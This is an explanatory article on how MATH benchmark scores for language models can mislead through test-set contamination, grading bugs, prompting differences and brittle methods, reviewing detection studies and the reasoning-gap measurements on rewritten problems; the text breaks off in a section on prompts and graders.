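# Contamination and robustness critiques of high MATH benchmark scores

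## What a MATH score measures and how it can mislead

MATH is a set of 12,500 competition problems that AI developers have used since 2021 to measure how well language models solve math problems. When the set first appeared, the best model answered about 7% of the test problems correctly. In January 2026, the best model answered more than 96% correctly.

Researchers disagree about what the rise in MATH scores means. Contest problems and their solutions are on public websites, so a model may have read the test problems during training, which researchers call contamination. A model that never saw the test problems may still have learned methods that work on familiar contest problems but fail when a condition changes. Such a model lacks robustness, the ability to maintain its accuracy when a problem's wording, numbers or conditions change. To judge either objection, readers need to know what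 the score counts, because prompts and grading programs also affect it, sometimes by more than ten points.

### The problems

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected the MATH problems from American high-school contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. The contests span decades, and many of their problems are on the website of Art of Problem Solving, a community of contest students. The dataset has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems in seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often Level 1, and AIME problems are Level 5.

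One of the easier MATH problems gives Tom a red, a green and a blue marble plus three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different pairs he can choose. Either both marbles are yellow, which can happen in one way, or they have different colors, which can happen in $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ ways, so the answer is 7. Every problem comes with a worked solution like this one, which ends with the answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The grading program compares the boxed answer in the model's output with the reference answer and ignores everything else. It allows for trivial differences, so 0.5 matches 1/2. A MATH score is the percentage of test problems on which the two answers match.

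To estimate human performance, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. Twenty problems give only a rough estimate, but the results show that the set was hard for educated adults and that a perfect score was within reach for people very good at mathematics.

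Most recent scores come from MATH-500, a smaller set that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They were training models at OpenAI to judge the individual steps of a solution and wanted more than 7,500 problems to train on, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. The 500 resemble the full test set in subject and difficulty, so the expected score hardly changes, but individual scores are noisier. At 96% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points on 500 problems and under 0.3 on 5,000.

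OpenAI published training data containing model-written solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, including nine tenths of the original test set. A developer who trains a model on those data and then reports its accuracy on all 5,000 test problems is partly reporting accuracy on training problems.

### The score history

The table starts with the baseline from Hendrycks and colleagues. The figures for Minerva, a Google model, come from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The figures for OpenAI's models come from Lightman and colleagues for May 2023, the public score table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* for GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) for o1. The last row is an independent measurement from *MATH 500*, a leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models.

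| Date | Model | Score | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | Final answer only, no working |
| 2022 | Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 33.6% | One answer with chain of thought |
| 2022 | The same Minerva model | 50.3% | Majority vote over 64 answers with chain of thought |
| May 2023 | A model built on GPT-4 | 78.2% | Best of many answers, as ranked by a second model; MATH-500 |
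| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | One answer with chain of thought |
| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | One answer after a long chain of thought |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.4% | One answer with chain of thought; 500 problems |

The right-hand column matters as much as the scores. A chain of thought is the written working that a model produces before its answer. In 2021, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out its steps first, probably because one early mistake led to errors in the steps that followed. Hendrycks and colleagues also extrapolated from the models they had and estimated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. The next year, a version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters reached 43.4%. It had trained on a large body of technical text, and it wrote out its working for many attempts at each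 problem and gave the most common answer.

Majority voting samples many solutions to the same problem and submits the most common final answer. The right answer tends to recur more often than any one wrong answer, so the vote beats a single try. It raised the largest Minerva model's score by almost 17 points without any change to the model. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and used a second model, trained to spot faulty steps, to choose which one to submit. The table seems to show a decline in 2023 because their 78.2% describes a model plus this compute-heavy selection procedure, while GPT-4 Turbo's 64.3% is what a user would have got by asking once.

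Tool use is a smaller concern here. A calculator or code interpreter gives a model an advantage on contest arithmetic, but none of these reports describes using one on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues explicitly ruled out tools for Minerva, as OpenAI did for o3, the successor to o1.

Even when a model gives only one answer per problem, its reported scores can vary a lot. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported a score of 60.3% for GPT-4o, its main model at the time. OpenAI's own table lists 76.6% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a warning that such tests are sensitive to prompting. For o1, the table lists 96.4% on MATH-500, while Vals AI measured 90.4%. For o3, the figures are 97.8% and 94.6%. Vals AI uses a different prompt and describes its test as a sample of 500 diverse problems, which may not be the same 500 that OpenAI uses. A five-point gap between a developer's score and another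 tester's is therefore not very meaningful.

A MATH score also depends on the difficulty of the problems tested. The research group Epoch AI tests models only on the 1,324 Level 5 problems, the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* reports a score of 51% on them, far below the model's overall score in OpenAI's table. The best Level 5 score is now 98%, so this tier also has little room left to measure improvement.

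Differences between the top MATH scores mean little. In the Vals AI ranking, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 solved 482, 481 and 480 of the 500 problems (96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%). OpenAI wrote in 2024 that MATH no longer effectively distinguished its best models from their rivals, and Vals AI has since archived the test and stopped running it on new models.

### Grading errors

Because the grader reads only the final answer, it can give or withhold credit wrongly. The first MATH paper contains an example of undeserved credit. GPT-2 was asked for the minimum of $\frac{a^2+b^2}{a-b}$ for positive numbers with $a > b$ and $ab = 8$. It wrote a string of invalid inequalities but ended on the correct answer, 8. To estimate how often this happens, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model's answers to 100 random problems, 20 from each level, and found faulty or incomplete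 reasoning behind about 8% of the correct answers. At Level 5 the rate was 30%, but that figure rests on very few cases because the model missed many of the 20 problems.

The opposite error, a correct answer that scores zero, has had larger effects. The clearest case involves the Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program from the research group EleutherAI for scoring models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's own reference solutions through it, and the solutions scored about 70% when they should have scored 100%.

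The error arose because the harness removed the box around the reference answer before passing it to Math Verify, one of its scoring methods, which finds an answer by looking for that box. Given a bare fraction such as 9/7, the parser returned nothing, and the harness marked the problem wrong even when the model had solved it. The developers fixed the bug in August 2025. Under the old version, a model that solved every problem would have lost roughly 30 points, so published scores that used this method before the fix may be far too low. This bug did not affect the Vals AI figures, because the company used the grader that came with the data of Lightman and colleagues.

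Models can also lose points for formatting. In Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* test, a model must put its answer on the last line in a prescribed form, and a correct answer in any other form gets no credit. Epoch AI runs three graders side by side (a text comparison, an algebra program and another language model), which at least makes disagreements visible. Anyone who doubts a grader can run the answer key through it, which is the check that exposed the harness bug.

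### Contamination and lack of robustness

Grading errors and voting schemes distort a score but don't show how the model got its answers. Contamination and lack of robustness are both doubts about how it got them, and people often confuse the two.

A benchmark is contaminated when its test problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. A model that has seen the marble problem with its solution can answer 7 from memory, without counting any pairs. MATH is highly vulnerable to this because its problems were public for years before they became part of a benchmark, and its test answers are public too. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where students post, discuss and rephrase the problems. Lightman and colleagues searched their mathematical training data for copies of MATH problems and removed what they found, but said they could not guarantee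 that they had removed them all, because a search for matching text misses rephrased problems. Vals AI raises the same doubt about the high scores on its own leaderboard, and *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports strong evidence that parts of MATH were in the training data of four small open models.

Some of the leakage comes from MATH's own training set. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) matched 228 of the 5,000 test questions, and 167 of the test solutions, to passages in the training problems. A match required a shared run of 20 words or tokens for questions and 30 for solutions. Some matches may be stock contest phrasing, so 228 is not a count of duplicated problems. Even so, a developer who follows the rules and uses only the official training problems may still show a model some of the test.

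A model can lack robustness even if it has not memorized any leaked test problems. Suppose it has learned from many similar problems to solve the marble problem by counting the pairs of different colors and adding one. If Tom gets an extra purple marble, the method still works: $\binom{5}{2} + 1 = 11$. But if he instead loses two of the yellow marbles, he can no longer draw a yellow pair, so the correct answer is 6 and the model answers 7. The model has learned a method without learning when it applies, and the original test can't detect this because the condition for using the method always holds there.

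Training on the 7,500 official training problems is legitimate, but it invites this weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues supplied the problems so that models could learn useful heuristics from them. But the training and test problems come from the same contests and share a style, so shortcuts that work on one set will tend to work on the other. OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had included training problems from MATH and from GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in GPT-4's training data. It advised readers to treat the GSM-8K score as something between a test of general ability and the result of tuning for that benchmark, and the same caution seems right for MATH.

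How much training on MATH helps depends on the model. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that further training on MATH did not improve Minerva but significantly improved the general-purpose model it was built on. A model already trained on a lot of mathematics may have little to gain from the MATH problems. It could still have picked up the same narrow habits from other contest material, which is plentiful on the web.

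Contamination and brittle methods can look alike because both can make accuracy drop when someone changes the problems. Researchers in 2024 measured such a drop, the "reasoning gap", by rewriting MATH problems with new values. Schaeffer and colleagues showed the effect of contamination alone by training small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, and at around 100 copies their scores jumped to the maximum. Accuracy fell to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. Models this small could hardly do mathematics, so they had little besides memorized text to rely on. A large model may have memorized a problem and also be able to solve it, in which case the leak adds nothing to its score. If a large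 model fails on an altered problem, the cause could be a leaked original or a brittle method, and telling them apart takes evidence about the training data.

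## How to tell whether test problems were in the training data

If a developer publishes a model's training text, anyone can search it for the test problems. Most developers keep that text secret, so outsiders have to infer from the model's behavior whether the problems were in it. Finding a leak doesn't show how many points it added to the score, and in the best-documented case it added close to none.

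### Searching the training text

The usual method is to search for n-grams that a test problem shares with a training document. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A long shared run is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, ran this search on the training data for their own models. They had further trained an existing model, Code Llama, on 55 billion tokens of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code, all of which they released. They counted a hit when a 30-gram from a MATH test problem or its solution appeared in the web pages or the code. About 7% of the problems had a hit, but only 0.6% of the solutions did.

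To see what the model could have learned from these pages, they read 100 of the hits between a problem and a web page. In 41 cases, the page had no solution, only a list of problems, a discussion or some hints. Another 49 pages had a different solution with the right answer, and 9 had a wrong answer or none. Only one page contained the solution from MATH itself, though the model could have learned the right answer from about half of the pages.

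They then compared the accuracy of the larger model, with 34 billion parameters, on problems with and without a hit.

| Difficulty | Problems with a hit | Accuracy with a hit | Accuracy without a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11 | 72.73% | 61.50% |
| Level 2 | 28 | 35.71% | 40.18% |
| Level 3 | 56 | 30.36% | 26.88% |
| Level 4 | 94 | 14.89% | 16.61% |
| Level 5 | 181 | 6.08% | 6.39% |

Llemma's accuracy on matched and unmatched problems has to be compared level by level, because almost half of the matched problems are Level 5, while only about a quarter of the test is. The percentages imply that Llemma solved 60 of the 370 matched problems. It would have solved 60.2 if it had been as accurate on them as on unmatched problems of the same levels. Its solutions also shared very few 30-grams with the web pages, and most of those were common number sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers.

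This search gives a lower bound on contamination because it misses reworded problems that no longer share a 30-gram with the original. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in OpenAI's 2023 search. Searching for shorter sequences catches more copies but also more stock phrases. When Azerbayev and colleagues repeated the search with 20-grams, they got similar results plus some false matches. Llemma was also built on Code Llama, which was built on Llama 2, whose training data are secret. The model may therefore have seen some of the "unmatched" problems before its mathematical training began, which would make the matched and unmatched groups look more alike than they should.

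### Probing a model whose training text is secret

In partial-prompt completion, the tester shows a model the start of a problem and checks whether it writes the rest word for word, which requires no access to the training text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, applied this test to Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One MATH-500 problem is to count the exponents $n$ greater than 1 for which $2^{24}$ is the $n$th power of a whole number. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question, about divisors. The opening words don't hint at $2^{24}$, so Qwen is very unlikely to have guessed the rest.

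Wu and colleagues also ran the test on LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems from May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models came out. The figures below are the shares of problems each model completed exactly.

| Model | Test set | Given 80% of the text | Given 60% | Given 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
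| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The 80% column is the weakest evidence. The last fifth of a contest problem is often just a request to find a quantity already defined, so a model can guess the wording. Given 80% of the text, both models exactly completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems, even though Qwen could not have seen them. Given 60%, neither model completed any LiveMathBench problem exactly, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed more than half of MATH-500.

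LiveMathBench is an imperfect control because its problems are much harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of them when given the full text, and harder problems may also be harder to continue. The AIME contest offers a closer comparison because its style barely changes from year to year. Given 60% of the text, the same model, which was released between the 2024 and 2025 contests, completed 6 of 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. The numbers are small, but they fit a leak better than a general ability to predict how contest problems continue.

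A model may have been trained on the test problems even if its completion rate is low. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the problems, while Qwen3-14B, the chat model that Alibaba built from it, completed 7.4%. The chat model's training included all of the base model's training data, so the later training evidently changed how the model responds to a fragment of text. Testers should therefore use the base model where one is available, but many commercial developers offer only the chat version.

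Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the right final answer after seeing only part of a problem. With 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this for 53.6% of MATH-500 problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 2.4%. This difference means little, because this version of Llama got only 1.6% right when it had the whole problem. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison, since it correctly answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones. Qwen's rate is still far higher, but Llama's 15.0% suggests that a fair number of these answers can be guessed or that Llama has seen some of the problems too.

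Another method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a problem, and does not ask it to write anything. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call it CoDeC. The tester first measures the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a problem on its own. The tester then places another problem from the same dataset in front of it and measures again. For a dataset the model has never seen, the extra problem usually helps, because it reveals the style and subject of what follows. If the model trained on the dataset, the extra problem adds little and tends to disrupt recall, so confidence falls. For a dataset of $N$ problems, with $\Delta(x_i)$ as the change in average log-probability for problem $x_i$, the score is

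$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0],$$

which is simply the share of problems on which confidence fell.

Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on models with public training data, and datasets from a model's training text scored higher than unseen ones in 99.9% of comparisons. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination, scores from 60% to 80% as ambiguous, and scores below 60% as generally showing no evidence of it. Unseen datasets can score from 0% to 60% depending on how varied they are, so the researchers advise comparing several models on the same dataset. The method failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because heavy tuning for chat and reasoning had impaired its handling of ordinary text.

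In October 2026, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* reported CoDeC scores on MATH for four small models: 70.8% for Falcon3-3B, 51.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B and 26.3% for Gemma 2 2B. An older model, Pythia-1.4B, scored 14.9% and served as the reference because its training text predates the benchmark, though not the contests that the problems came from. The paper concludes that much of its MATH test set is solvable by recall, which goes well beyond the evidence. A CoDeC score of 46% does not mean that the model has memorized 46% of the problems, and by the thresholds above only Falcon reaches even the ambiguous range. The gap from Pythia is a reason for suspicion, but training on the official training set, which developers are allowed to do, could also explain it. The paper's version of MATH has 9,951 problems and the official test set has only 5,000, so at least 4,951 of the paper's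 problems must come from the official training set.

Zawalski and colleagues scored MATH-500 separately, without the official training problems. Several models scored high on the problem statements, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking came close to the 80% line, but every model scored rather low on the solutions. Azerbayev and colleagues similarly found that copies of the problems were common on the web, but copies of MATH's own solutions were rare.

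### How many points a leak adds

Llemma's training text contained hundreds of test problems, with no visible effect on its accuracy. This may be because the effect depends on the number of copies. In the controlled experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, the scores of small models jumped only at around 100 copies of the test set.

The probabilities changed much earlier. According to the researchers' extrapolation, a single copy made the test solutions more predictable for almost all of the models than any amount of clean training text would have. A leak can therefore show up clearly in a test based on probabilities while adding nothing to the score. CoDeC and similar methods can help establish that a leak exists, but they can't measure its effect on the score.

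The threshold of 100 copies probably does not carry over to large models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model in the experiment trained on roughly 7 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. In the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for its largest training runs, 100 copies would be about 0.0004%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text diluted the effect of the leak, which suggests that the threshold is higher for large models. They also found that bigger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that it is lower. Experiments on models of this size cannot show which effect would be stronger at a thousand times the scale.

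The experiment also used exact copies of problems with their official solutions, which is much stronger contamination than the lists and forum threads that Azerbayev and colleagues found. Because the models could hardly do mathematics, memorization could help them more than it could help a model that can already solve most contest problems.

Comparing a model's scores at low and high temperature could be an easy check for contamination. Temperature controls how often a model picks words other than its most likely choice. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about 2. A single deviation can throw off a model that is repeating a memorized solution, and long solutions were more fragile because they give the model more chances to deviate. It is unknown whether this pattern also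 holds for large models, which can recover from a slip by reasoning.

The effect of a leak on a score depends on three quantities. Let $c$ be the share of test problems that leaked, $m$ the model's accuracy on those problems, and $a$ its accuracy on unseen problems of the same difficulty. The reported score is $cm + (1-c)a$. Without the leak it would have been $a$, so

$$\text{inflation} = cm + (1-c)a - a = c(m - a).$$

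If 10% of the problems leaked and a model gets 95% of those right but 85% of the others, the leak adds one point.

For Llemma, 370 of the 5,000 test problems were matched, so $c$ is 7.4%. Its accuracy was 16.2% on the matched problems and works out to 16.3% on unmatched problems with the same mix of difficulty levels, so the estimated inflation is about zero. With only 370 matched problems, a real difference of three or four points between the groups could go undetected, but even that would change the overall score by less than 0.3 points.

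For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wu and colleagues measured a MATH-500 score of 72.2%. Its accuracy on comparable unseen problems is unknown, but the formula still gives an upper bound. Suppose that the leaked share is the 54.6% of problems that it completed from 60% of the text, and that it answered every one of them correctly, so $m = 1$. Its accuracy on the rest must then be

$$a = \frac{0.722 - 0.546}{1 - 0.546} \approx 0.39,$$

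and the inflation is $0.546 \times (1 - 0.39)$, or about 33 points.

The true figure is probably much lower, because Qwen could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. If its accuracy on unseen problems, $a$, is 60%, then $m$ is 82% and the leak adds 12 points to its score. But the leaked share may be higher than 54.6%, since the completion test misses problems that Qwen saw only in reworded form, and a larger $c$ would raise the bound. Narrowing the range requires measuring $a$ on new problems of similar difficulty, which is part of the appeal of MATH(), a version of the benchmark that generates them.

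The same leak can inflate a very high score by less. With $m = 1$, the largest possible inflation for a score $s$ is $c(1-s)/(1-c)$. A model that scores 96% with 54.6% of the problems leaked must have solved at least 91% of the others, so the leak can have added at most about 5 points. This bound assumes that the other problems are unseen. If 90% of the test had leaked, the bound would be 36 points.

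### Why random rewards raise Qwen's score

The suspicion about Qwen drew wide attention in 2025 because of a strange result involving reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts a problem many times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen's scores on standard math benchmarks rose even when the rewards were random, while Llama's hardly changed. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something Qwen already had.

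Shao and colleagues pointed to a quirk of the training algorithm, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit never restricts increases for that token. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. They argued that in Qwen's case this includes useful habits such as working through a problem in code.

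Wu and colleagues accept that random rewards amplify existing tendencies but think the tendency in this case is to recall leaked answers. They first showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat format and 72.2% without it. Much of the apparent improvement from training therefore came from the model adapting to the format and recovering toward 72.2%, rather than from better mathematics.

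To test for recall, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of five and ten steps, which no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at five steps that faded at ten. They take this as confirmation that leaked problems explain the gain on MATH-500. But long decimal arithmetic differs from contest mathematics in many other ways. A habit such as setting up a solution in code may help with a word problem but not with a string of fractions. The test therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of leaked problems from the effect of such habits.

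More recent evidence shows that random rewards can raise accuracy without any leak. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on newly generated arithmetic problems. The rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4 points at the end of the main training phase, and by 27 points, from 13.5%, early in a second phase that used higher-quality and more task-focused text. The effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 27-point gain, and random rewards lowered accuracy at some later checkpoints. OLMo-3-7B also showed large gains, though later in its second phase.

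In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best run still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no questions to remember during this training, so it must have improved by making better use of skills it already had. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

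A gain from random rewards is therefore poor evidence of contamination. But Mao and colleagues did not test their models on MATH, so recall may still account for some of Qwen's gain there. The case that MATH problems leaked into Qwen's training data rests on the completion test, and it does not depend on how the gain from random rewards is explained.

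## How to measure the reasoning gap with rewritten problems

Changing the numbers in old problems gives a tester unseen problems of similar difficulty. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems for this purpose. When a problem counted as solved only if the model also solved three new versions of it, the number GPT-4 solved fell by 58%, and twelve other models had even larger percentage drops.

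Srivastava and colleagues called this loss the reasoning gap and presented it as a measure of memorization. The AI news site The Decoder, in its article *Researchers identify a "reasoning gap" in large AI models*, likewise took the result as a sign that the models drew on their training data and did not really understand the problems. Some of the loss probably does come from recall, but lucky guesses, formatting errors and new versions that are harder than the originals also contribute to it.

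### From a problem to a program

The researchers, from a company called Consequent AI, rewrote each problem by hand as a program with three parts. `inputs` draws random values within limits that keep the problem sensible, `problem` puts those values into the question, and `solution` computes the answer from them. They named the new benchmark MATH(), after the brackets that follow a function's name in code.

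A computer's random draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Srivastava and colleagues made each seed from the name of a month and the original text of the problem. Running all the programs with the seeds for December 2023 produces a set of new problems, called a snapshot, which a tester can feed to the usual grading program. The researchers published snapshots for October, November and December 2023 and planned to add three every quarter. They kept the programs secret because a published snapshot can end up in training data.

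One of the original problems asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. The word has $7!/2$ different arrangements. To count the ones with the E's together, treat EE as a single letter, which leaves $6!$ arrangements. The E's are together with probability $6!/(7!/2) = 2/7$, so the answer is 5/7. For a word of $n$ letters with two E's, the same steps give

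$$1 - \frac{(n-1)!}{n!/2} = 1 - \frac{2}{n} = \frac{n-2}{n}.$$

The program builds a random string of 6 to 16 letters with two E's and returns this fraction in lowest terms. GPT-4 solved the original problem but only one of the three new versions.

The results don't prove that GPT-4 had remembered 5/7, because the new versions are also harder. They require the model to count the letters in a meaningless string, which is awkward for a system that reads tokens. The other letters can also repeat, and in a 16-letter string they almost always do. Repeats don't change the answer, because the extra factors cancel, but anyone following the official solution has to notice this.

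Recall is a more natural explanation in another case. Euler's polynomial $n^2 - n + 41$ gives primes for many small values of $n$, and the problem asks for the smallest positive $n$ at which its values at $n$ and $n+1$ share a factor greater than 1. The answer is 41. At least one model solved the original problem, but none solved the new versions. But a model could also have got the original right by repeating 41, the most prominent number in the question.

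### How to calculate the gap

Static accuracy, $S$, is the share of original problems that a model answers correctly. Functional accuracy, $F$, is the share that it answers correctly in the original form and in every snapshot. The reasoning gap is the relative fall from one to the other, $(S-F)/S$. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems (25.98%) and 541 in all four forms (10.82%), so its gap was

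$$\frac{25.98 - 10.82}{25.98} = \frac{1299 - 541}{1299} \approx 58.35\%.$$

GPT-4's reasoning gap of 58% therefore corresponds to a drop of about 15 percentage points in its score. The distinction between the two measures matters most for weak models. StripedHyena-Nous-7B fell from 1.86% to 0.52%, a gap of 72% but a loss of 1.3 points.

A model gets no credit for solving the new versions of a problem if it missed the original, so Srivastava and colleagues could limit their work to the 2,060 problems that at least one of their models had solved. Under this rule, chance can only widen the gap. A lucky answer to an original problem raises $S$ but usually doesn't count toward $F$, and correct answers to the new versions can't make up for a careless mistake on the original.

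Some problems had no new versions because they were already as general as possible or allowed only one form. The snapshots repeated these problems unchanged, so GPT-4 passed them automatically, and they account for 239 of its 541 successes. Of the 1,060 solved problems that changed, it solved 302 in every form, so its gap on those is $1 - 302/1060$, or about 71%. The Decoder wrote that GPT-4 had solved 541 of 5,000 "dynamic" problems, but 239 of the 541 never changed, and nobody had rewritten 2,940 of the 5,000.

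The same correction works for the other models. Only problems that changed can be lost, so dividing the reported gap by the share of solved problems that changed gives the gap on those problems alone. The first two columns of figures come from Srivastava and colleagues, and the last column gives the corrected gap.

| Model | Reported gap | Share of solved problems that changed | Gap on changed problems |
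|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.35% | 81.60% | 71.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.03% | 80.33% | 78.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.66% | 76.71% | 84.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.30% | 75.97% | 87.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 67.17% | 75.90% | 88.5% |
| StripedHyena-Nous-7B | 72.04% | 72.04% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 74.34% | 85.53% | 86.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 80.31% | 83.46% | 96.2% |

The reported gaps for the other five models (two versions of Yi-34B, Qwen-7B, WizardCoder-Python-34B and a second StripedHyena) were between 66% and 70%. StripedHyena-Nous-7B solved 93 original problems. Of these, 26 had no new versions, and it failed at least one version of each of the other 67. It may have recalled or guessed its correct answers, but very few can have come from a method it applied reliably.

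### How much of the gap could be chance

Functional accuracy requires four correct answers to the same problem. Suppose that a model has memorized nothing and solves every version of every problem with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Its static accuracy is $p$ and its functional accuracy is $p^4$, so the gap is

$$\frac{p - p^4}{p} = 1 - p^3.$$

At $p = 0.75$ the gap is 58%, almost exactly GPT-4's figure, but with only one snapshot it would be $1 - p$, or 25%. Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap was already close to its final size with one snapshot, grew slightly with two and barely changed after three, so they used three. Their result rules out the simplest chance explanation, in which every problem is equally uncertain.

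It doesn't rule out a mixture of solid knowledge and guesswork. Suppose instead that a model always solves 541 problems and has a 17% chance of solving each version of the other 4,459. It would solve about 1,299 originals, as GPT-4 did. The table compares the gaps expected under the two assumptions.

| Assumption | One snapshot | Two snapshots | Three snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance on every version | 25% | 44% | 58% |
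| 541 problems certain, 17% chance on the rest | 48% | 57% | 58% |

The second row roughly matches the pattern that Srivastava and colleagues describe, again with no memorization. But 17% is a high success rate for guesses at contest answers, even if many answers are small whole numbers. It is also the lowest average rate that would account for all 758 lost problems, and higher or more uneven rates would make the one-snapshot gap smaller. If the one-snapshot gap was well above 48%, guessing can't explain the whole loss.

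Srivastava and colleagues also found that the gap widened with difficulty, both for GPT-4 and for the models combined. They suggested that the models reasoned through easy problems and relied more on memory for hard ones. Chance would produce the same trend, because models are less reliable on hard problems. Under the first assumption, the gap is 27% when $p$ is 0.9 and 66% when $p$ is 0.7.

Reporting average accuracy on the new versions alongside the stricter score better isolates the effect of new numbers. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) did this in *VAR-MATH* for rewritten problems from the 2023 AMC and two years of the AIME. Their strict score counts a problem only if a model solves all of its new versions (up to five). These are their results for two small models on the AMC problems.

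| Model | Original problems | Average over new versions | All new versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |

Light-R1 lost about 3 points with new numbers and another 21 under the strict scoring rule. Qwen lost 14 points with new numbers alone, a relative fall of 38%, which is much harder to attribute to the scoring rule. Yao and colleagues interpret Qwen's fall as a sign of contamination, although a brittle method could also cause it.

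Light-R1's results also suggest that a model's chance of success varies a lot from problem to problem. If Light-R1 had solved every version independently with probability 0.758, it would have got all five versions right on about 25% of the problems, but it did so on 54.9%.

Average accuracy on new versions is also the right input for the inflation formula, which uses the model's accuracy on comparable unseen problems. Using GPT-4's functional accuracy of 10.82% instead would count every lucky guess and inconsistent answer as the effect of a leak.

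### The prompt and the grader

Srivastava and colleagues showed each model a few example questions with answers and did not ask for chain of thought. GPT-4 solved only 26% of the original problems this way, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3% when it wrote out its steps. GPT-4's score in the experiment was therefore far below what people were getting from such models.

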